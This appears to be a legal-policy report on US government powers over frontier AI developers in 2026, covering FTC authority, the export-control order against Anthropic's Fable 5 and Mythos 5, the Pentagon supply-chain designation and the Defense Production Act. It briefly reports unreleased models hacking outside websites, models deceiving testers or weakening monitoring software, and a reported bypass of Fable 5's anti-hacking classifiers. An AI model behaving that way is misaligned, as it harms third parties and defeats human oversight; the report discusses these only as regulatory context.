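No lawsuit, settlement or decision to close the case had been reported by early December. Even before the Commission accuses a company of anything, an investigation can require staff to collect documents and executives to testify under oath, and it can leave investors uncertain about the outcome. The Commission can also obtain internal safety records that customers and outside researchers never see.

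However, developers had disclosed many of the incidents themselves. If those disclosures become evidence against them, their lawyers may advise them to publish less about future incidents.

### False safety claims

The Institute for Law & AI ranked the FTC's power last among the five authorities it considered most promising. That seems about right for a full oversight regime, but policing false safety claims is part of the Commission's usual work. It would have to show that a developer made a misleading claim that mattered to customers. It would be easy to make a case against a developer that advertised a safeguard it had switched off, or denied an incident its staff had recorded.

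In December 2024 the Commission brought another facial recognition case, accusing the software company IntelliVision of falsely claiming that its product was free of gender and racial bias and that it had trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used pictures of about 100,000 people. All five commissioners supported the settlement, including Ferguson, who had opposed the Rytr case three months earlier. A deception case against an AI developer is therefore more likely than an unfairness case to survive a change of majority.

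Many statements about AI safety are harder to challenge. A promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, and developers usually hedge their forecasts. Some of the most important commitments appear in long technical documents that few customers read, so a company could argue that they did not influence anyone's purchase. The Commission also has less to use against a developer that promises nothing about safety than against one that publishes detailed commitments and breaks them.

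### Injuries to customers and strangers

The Commission's unfairness authority fits best where a product has already hurt identifiable people and an inexpensive precaution would have helped prevent the harm. If an agent leaked its user's bank details because the developer had skipped a basic security test, the Commission could follow the Rite Aid complaint almost step by step.

The agents that hacked outside websites are a less familiar case. People whose data a website lost had no dealings with the developer and could not have protected themselves, so the second part of the test would be easy to meet. The Commission might have a case even though these people were not the developer's customers. In 2021, to protect people who were being spied on, it banned the maker of SpyFone, an app for secretly monitoring other people's phones, from the surveillance business.

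The Commission would still need to prove that the hacking caused substantial injury. If an agent broke into a website and the developer reported it quickly, the break-in might take up some of the owner's staff time and harm no users. On the third part of the test, the balance of benefits, the Commission would again do better to challenge a missing precaution, such as monitoring the internet connection during testing, than the model as a whole. A widely used model has large benefits for consumers, and all of them would count in the developer's favour.

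### Catastrophic misuse and risks inside the laboratory

Catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, fits the test badly even though the possible injury is enormous. If, hypothetically, weak safeguards created a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would cost $100 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. That is more than in most consumer cases, but the attack would not be "likely" in ordinary English.

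In the LabMD case, the Commission argued that a practice can violate Section 5 if it creates a small chance of a very large injury. The Atlanta appeals court rejected that reading in 2016 when it suspended the Commission's order, writing that "likely" does not include "something that has a low likelihood". Another court could disagree, because that ruling was preliminary and the court's final decision in 2018 rested on the order's vagueness. But without the Commission's broader reading, Section 5 would cover a catastrophic risk only once the harm was quite probable.

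The developer would also argue that the attacker, not the company, caused the harm. Wyndham, a hotel group, made a similar argument after hackers stole its guests' payment details, but in 2015 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm that criminals inflict. Ferguson's view in the Rytr case supports the developer, because a general-purpose model has far more legitimate uses than a tool for writing reviews. The Commission could distinguish the cases by pointing to safeguards that the developer left out, but Ferguson, its chair, would have to explain why the argument he made for Rytr does not protect OpenAI.

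Section 5 is least suited to risks inside the laboratory. A model that deceives its testers or weakens the software that monitors it has not injured a consumer, and a company that trains a dangerous model without selling it may have made no claim to consumers about it. The 2026 incidents gave the Commission a basis to act only because some of the unreleased models had hacked outside websites. If the developers had contained the models, the same behaviour would probably have remained outside Section 5, though it might have been just as strong a warning.

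Ferguson has said that companies should not release AI systems that are unsafe. Section 5 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a system. To block a release, the Commission would have to learn of the danger in time and persuade a judge that the release itself would be deceptive or unfair. If it instead claimed a general power to license models under a 1914 statute, it would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

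## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

The Federal Trade Commission has no power to license AI models, but the US Commerce Department has long licensed exports. On 12 June 2026 the department used its export powers to order Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals. Anthropic switched the models off for all users the same day, and the order stayed in force for 18 days. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

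### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of these safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

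At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main instruction was that Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

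Under export law, a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a visiting student in Boston as well as a customer in Paris, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations named in an annex to his second letter could use Mythos 5 again, as could Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US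 interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers could not tell from this what standard Fable 5 had failed or later met.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Administration officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more powerful version's full hacking abilities.

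Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor, known software flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

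Anthropic's account is more specific than the government's, and outsiders could check parts of it. The government has published no evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards, although their weakness was supposedly the reason for the order.

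On 12 June, though, Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Officials could not be sure how far the reported technique would extend, and waiting until they were certain might have taken too long. The order also led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

The choice of Anthropic as the target is harder to defend. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to answer.

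### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security often sends such letters to chip companies about sales to China, and Nvidia received some in 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that these letters usually concern particular customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

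One of the letter's two legal grounds was section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, through a process involving several departments and public comment. The Commerce Secretary must then control exports of those technologies and can start with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

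Congress allowed the use of a letter, but only for technology that the process has identified as essential. Three days was far too short for public comment on Fable 5. The department could answer that it asked in 2018 for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, but asking for comments on a broad category does not amount to identifying a technology as essential. In a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

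The other ground was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve "military-intelligence" purposes in China, Russia or certain other countries.

The order also relied on the deemed-export rule in the export regulations, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Without this rule, an export control could not have covered the student in Boston.

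The legal theory would have been much simpler if Anthropic had given someone the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of advanced models to the list of controlled items, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In any case, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so the department had to argue that access alone was enough.

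### Is answering a prompt a release of technology?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not an export. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

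The bureau's advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the export regulations, so a provider does not have to ask about its customers' nationality. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the bureau applied the same reasoning to foreign customers who use software on an American server without downloading it. Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the order came out.

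In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters thought the bureau lacked this power. But legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, so a court might give this one little weight.

The department's best reply is that the model's answers might themselves be exports of technology. The export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 explained how to build export-controlled hacking software, the answer might meet that definition, and the user would certainly have received it. The 2014 opinion left room for this argument by stating that "there may be export of technology" even when no software is exported. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran their own programs on rented machines. A language model supplies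 expertise as well as computing power, so it is arguably closer to a consultant than to a rented computer.

This argument would support a control on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered every answer, including help with a wedding speech. The letter did not identify any controlled item that Fable 5's answers might help someone build. Rozenshtein concludes that the department would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. That defense depends on facts that the two sides disputed.

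The other reply is that people can copy a model by querying it. In a process called distillation, a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, the developer is slowly transferring technology by providing them.

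The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is nearly unreadable. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make answering a prompt a release either.

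The comparison is helpful but doesn't settle the matter, because the regulation's drafters chose the object code exclusion for one kind of product. A stronger objection is that distillation justifies a much narrower control. Distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so a licence requirement for customers who collect answers in bulk would address it without cutting off a Canadian programmer who asks 50 questions a day.

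The department's theory looks weak when applied to ordinary users and much stronger when applied to foreign employees who can access the model weights. But restricting those employees has a drawback because, as Rozenshtein points out, some of them might be the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

### Can a rule about listed countries cover all foreigners?

The military-intelligence rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers a few other countries, including Iran and North Korea. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of "use in, or diversion to" military intelligence in those countries. The order also covered citizens of France and Canada, which are not among those countries.

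The department can reasonably point to the word "diversion". The list describes where the military-intelligence use would take place, and an item can reach Russia through France. A Russian officer can open an account for an online model through a company in a friendly country, which is much easier than smuggling chips. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

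Under this reading, the list of countries would hardly limit the bureau, because anyone could pass on access to almost any online product. The rule also defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as essentially developing, making, operating or maintaining listed weapons and military equipment in support of a military-intelligence organisation. Searching a bank's software for flaws does not obviously qualify, and Lutnick did not explain in his letter which uses he had in mind. The bureau also reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, which is sensible for a sale to Russian military intelligence but odd when the user is a nurse in Toronto.

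Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it would better support a worldwide control. But the Secretary must consider lists of restricted countries and the technology's likely uses and users when deciding how strict a control should be. Lutnick treated every country alike, which suggests he gave these factors little weight.

### Had Anthropic already published the software?

Published software is generally exempt from the export regulations. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic, because Fable 5 was available to the public. An objection is that Anthropic offered the public a service and kept the software to itself. The exemption fits an open-weight model much better, because its developer lets anyone download the weights.

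Both sides would have trouble keeping their arguments consistent, and a court is unlikely to accept either side's premise without its consequence. If customers never receive the model, as Anthropic's defenders say, then Anthropic has not published it. If answering a prompt releases the model, as the department's theory implies, then Anthropic had released it to the whole world three days before the letter.

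A related protection may be more useful to a challenger. Under an amendment to IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, the President cannot use that law to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Section 4817 has a similar limit, which says the Secretary "may not control" under that section any technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. The essay overlooks this limit and treats the protection as one that export controls lack. The department would therefore have to show that Fable 5 and its answers are not informational materials. It could point out that the Treasury applies the protection to materials that already exist, while a model composes each answer on request.

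### Why no court ruled on the order

The order was hard to review because it was a private letter. The public learned its wording only when Bloomberg obtained a copy four days later, so customers who had lost access to the models could not at first check its legal grounds.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. Kessler told the House committee that "is-informed" letters do not need this review and that the order against Anthropic had not gone through it. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict all foreign use of a model with fewer checks than it would need to allow a single sale.

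The Export Control Reform Act also removes the usual route to court, because section 4821 of the same title of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. A challenger therefore cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that the department failed to give reasons, which was Illinois's fallback argument against Mobile Fortify. Constitutional and ultra vires claims are still available, but *NRC v. Texas* left little room for ultra vires claims, and most of the objections to the June order are that the department misread its own rules. A challenger would probably do best to start with the "may not control" clause, which is the closest thing to the specific prohibition that *NRC v. Texas* requires.

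Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, sued the government on 23 June in a federal court in Washington, DC. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and that its software team includes Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion could easily show a concrete injury because it knew exactly when and why it had lost access.

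Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling had been reported by early December. The withdrawal did not automatically end the case, because the government would have to prove that the case was moot. Lutnick's second letter would make that harder, since in it he reserved the right to adjust the restrictions. But Legion had its model back and so had less reason to pay for a long lawsuit.

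Anthropic had the strongest claim to bring, but it negotiated instead of suing. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, when its latest valuation was above $900 billion, and a public fight with its regulator would have been expensive even if it had won. HSF Kramer advises other businesses that cooperation may bring faster results than litigation. That is probably sound advice for a single company, but if every developer follows it, no court will review the government's reading of its powers.

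### Voluntary review after the order

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Government experts would test the models' hacking abilities. Officials and developers would choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

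*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the export order a stark contradiction of this promise. The order did contradict it in practice, but the two are legally compatible because the disclaimer begins "Nothing in this section" and so does not limit what the Commerce Department may do under other laws.

On 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It gave the model only to a small group of partners whose identities it had disclosed to the government, and said the government had asked for the restricted release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. OpenAI cooperated with the review, though it had complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

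The government apparently never sent OpenAI a formal order, so there was even less for a court to review than in Anthropic's case. The export power still mattered, because OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. At the July hearing, the Democrat Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer take part in the voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

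The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for details. A developer outside the talks cannot easily find out which models the framework covers or what a model must do to pass. The published order promised criteria for identifying "covered frontier models", but only the government and a few companies can read them, so no one else can use them to plan.

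The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced another export order against an AI model since then. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it has not used the power again, because is-informed letters are private and a recipient might prefer to settle quietly.

### Licensing without Congress

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system, because it now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Congress has never voted for such a system. Secrecy makes it easier for a government to abuse these powers by giving its political allies early access or delaying a competitor of a company it favours. The center gives the example of an administration that recognises the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic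 National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no way to find out under an unpublished framework.

The case for a power to stop a release is also strong. Hundreds of millions of people can start using a new model within days. If its safeguards fail badly, a rule that requires public comment will come months too late, and consumer protection law usually applies only after someone has been hurt. Sacks presented the June order as a last resort. The export power can also stop foreign employees from handling the weights of an unreleased model inside a developer's laboratory, where the Federal Trade Commission has little to act on.

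Support for a government power to restrict AI models is broader than the dispute over the order suggests. On the night of the order, Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided it was part of a transparent and fair statutory process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay a few days earlier. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and access to the courts. Bills to create a similar power are before Congress.

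Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but it is much harder to see how it could justify an order that applied "until further notice" and stated no reasons. A law could let officials stop a release immediately but require them to give the developer their evidence within a few days, and make the order lapse unless a judge extends it. The June order included neither of these safeguards, and section 4817 does not require them.

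An export control is also an awkward way to deal with a failed safeguard, because an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can. The June order worked as a general recall only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it learns to separate users this way, a similar order would leave the model available to everyone in the United States with the required citizenship or immigration status, while cutting off allies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing both models when it lost access in June.

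## Pentagon contracts and the Defense Production Act as controls on AI developers

In March 2026, three months before the June export order, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a different security power against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. The department objected to Anthropic's limits on what the military could do with its AI model, Claude, whereas in most disputes about governing AI, officials want limits and the company resists them.

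Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also threatened in 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to remove Anthropic's safety restrictions. In 2024, the Biden administration had used the same Act to make AI developers report on their largest models, including the results of safety tests.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Their contract terms came to allow the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a person deciding to fire. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at the time, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It gave Anthropic a top-secret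 facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. The company also believed that AI allowed surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Critics of the FBI's face searches make a similar complaint about driver-record laws. When the law does not yet address what a technology can do, a promise to use it only lawfully gives people little protection.

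In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its restrictions.

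Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close".

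### Two statutes with similar wording

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
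| Where a company can sue | Federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2010 law lets the Secretary act without first hearing from the supplier, but requires him to explain the decision to committees of Congress. The 2018 law requires the agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, unless an urgent security need justifies doing so afterwards.

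A designation keeps a supplier's products out of the government systems it covers, including those supplied through other contractors, but does not stop anyone else from buying them. After designating Anthropic, the department cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

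Government lawyers interpreted the designation under the 2010 law narrowly in court. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they said military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing software for a military system. The lawyers also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity". But his announcement had already hurt Anthropic's business. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries about dealing with it, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

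### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under the 2010 law was illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, which violates the First Amendment. A company that alleges retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then has to show that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

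The government's whole explanation came from a four-page memo in which Michael argued that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits on use had been in place for two years without causing concern, and officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public.

The government answered that it had acted only when Anthropic refused the contract clause, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had kept quiet. That is a plausible reason for ending the contract but a much less plausible one for using a label meant for saboteurs, because the department was still trying to sign a deal with Anthropic on the day the notice arrived.

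Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition, which she read as covering adversaries who secretly tamper with equipment, not suppliers that openly insist on a contract term. The department had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but it did not answer the company's evidence that it could not. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which the department and its contractors test before use. After delivery, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it off. Government lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

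The department also made procedural mistakes. Its records contained no discussion of a less intrusive measure, and Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters without the explanation that the law requires. Lin found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation, since the government had shown no emergency. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers, a type of ultra vires argument that has become very hard to win.

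Lin's ruling did not restore Anthropic's military business, and she stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. A week later Michael announced that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was outside Lin's jurisdiction. In April the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend it, giving more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's possible financial losses.

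### The appeals court's 2–1 decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority.

The main dispute was whether a "supply chain risk" requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had in mind hostile states and other bad actors. The majority gave the verbs their ordinary meanings: to "manipulate" a product is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" a function is to decline to allow it. The test was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade group.

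Under that test, the majority thought the department had ample evidence. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It rejected the due process claim because the department had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to object.

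Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs, together with the law's history, as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also objected that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit on its product's use is certain to "manipulate" that product once the department considers the limit unreasonable.

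Suppose a company sells mapping software under a licence that forbids using it to target weapons, and the software blocks such requests. The company has hidden nothing, and the buyer agreed to the terms. On the majority's reading, an agency could still treat the company as a supply-chain risk if it decided that the limit endangered national security and that no less intrusive measure would help. Many software licences restrict how customers may use the product, so this reading gives agencies a great deal of power over their suppliers.

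The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement between the courts, because an American company with no hostile ties is plainly "any person" but not obviously "an adversary". The constitutional disagreement is harder to explain, because both courts considered the same events and reached different conclusions about why the government acted.

Lin's account also makes the evidence of operational risk look weaker. In the example she discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation in a conversation with a software supplier, but Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it.

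The department's supporters make a stronger point about future operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders cannot plan around the uncertainty. In Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answers that a government dissatisfied with the model can choose not to buy it.

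The government replied in the California case that ordinary purchasing decisions would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This is a fair concern about a model that other companies build into their products. But Michael's memo did not mention it, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with suspended or debarred suppliers.

### The request for a rehearing

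On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. It argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the department skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The case was still pending in mid-November.

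After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Anthropic could win that appeal and still be shut out of military work, because the 2018 law alone is enough to exclude it. The D.C. Circuit's decision therefore matters more to the company than the California case does.

### The government's buying power

Lin distinguished the government's choices as a customer from its powers as a sovereign. A customer can refuse a product for almost any reason, and judges allow the government some leeway in managing its contractors. Lin thought calling a company a security threat and telling other businesses to avoid it went beyond a customer's choice. The D.C. Circuit saw the exclusion mainly as a dispute over a contract term.

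Hegseth's January memo was an ordinary purchasing decision, yet it applied to every company that wanted to sell AI services to the department, without a vote in Congress or a public comment period. A future Secretary could use the same method to require the opposite, such as a human decision before any lethal strike. Purchasing rules can also improve safety in less controversial ways. Anthropic had to pass security reviews before it could handle sensitive government data, and the department tests each new Claude model before using it.

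But buying power only affects companies that want the business, and it governs only what they sell to the government. It also lets the Pentagon easily avoid one developer's restrictions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on about the day Anthropic lost its place. A developer can refuse to let its model guide autonomous weapons, but unless its competitors refuse too, the military can use one of theirs. Only Congress could impose such a limit on all developers and on the department.

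The government still wanted Anthropic's technology after the designation. A few weeks later, in April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Lin cited this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

### The Defense Production Act and the reporting rule

The Defense Production Act lets the President direct private industry in the interests of "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. Section 705, the part that mattered for AI, allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department had mostly used this power to survey industries important to defence, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

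President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful general models. The order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, more than any developer was known to have used at the time. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require the government to approve models or give it power to stop a release.

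Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry groups argued that the Act was about production and did not allow the government to restrict companies, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's survey of existing powers called both arguments legally dubious. The first is weak because a duty to report does not restrict production, and section 705 plainly covers collecting information.

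The survey's author gave more weight to the objection that earlier surveys had described an industry at one moment, while the new rule required reports indefinitely. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush complained that using section 705 to question companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into people's lives. His remark does not bind a court, but it shows that the 2023 use was unusual.

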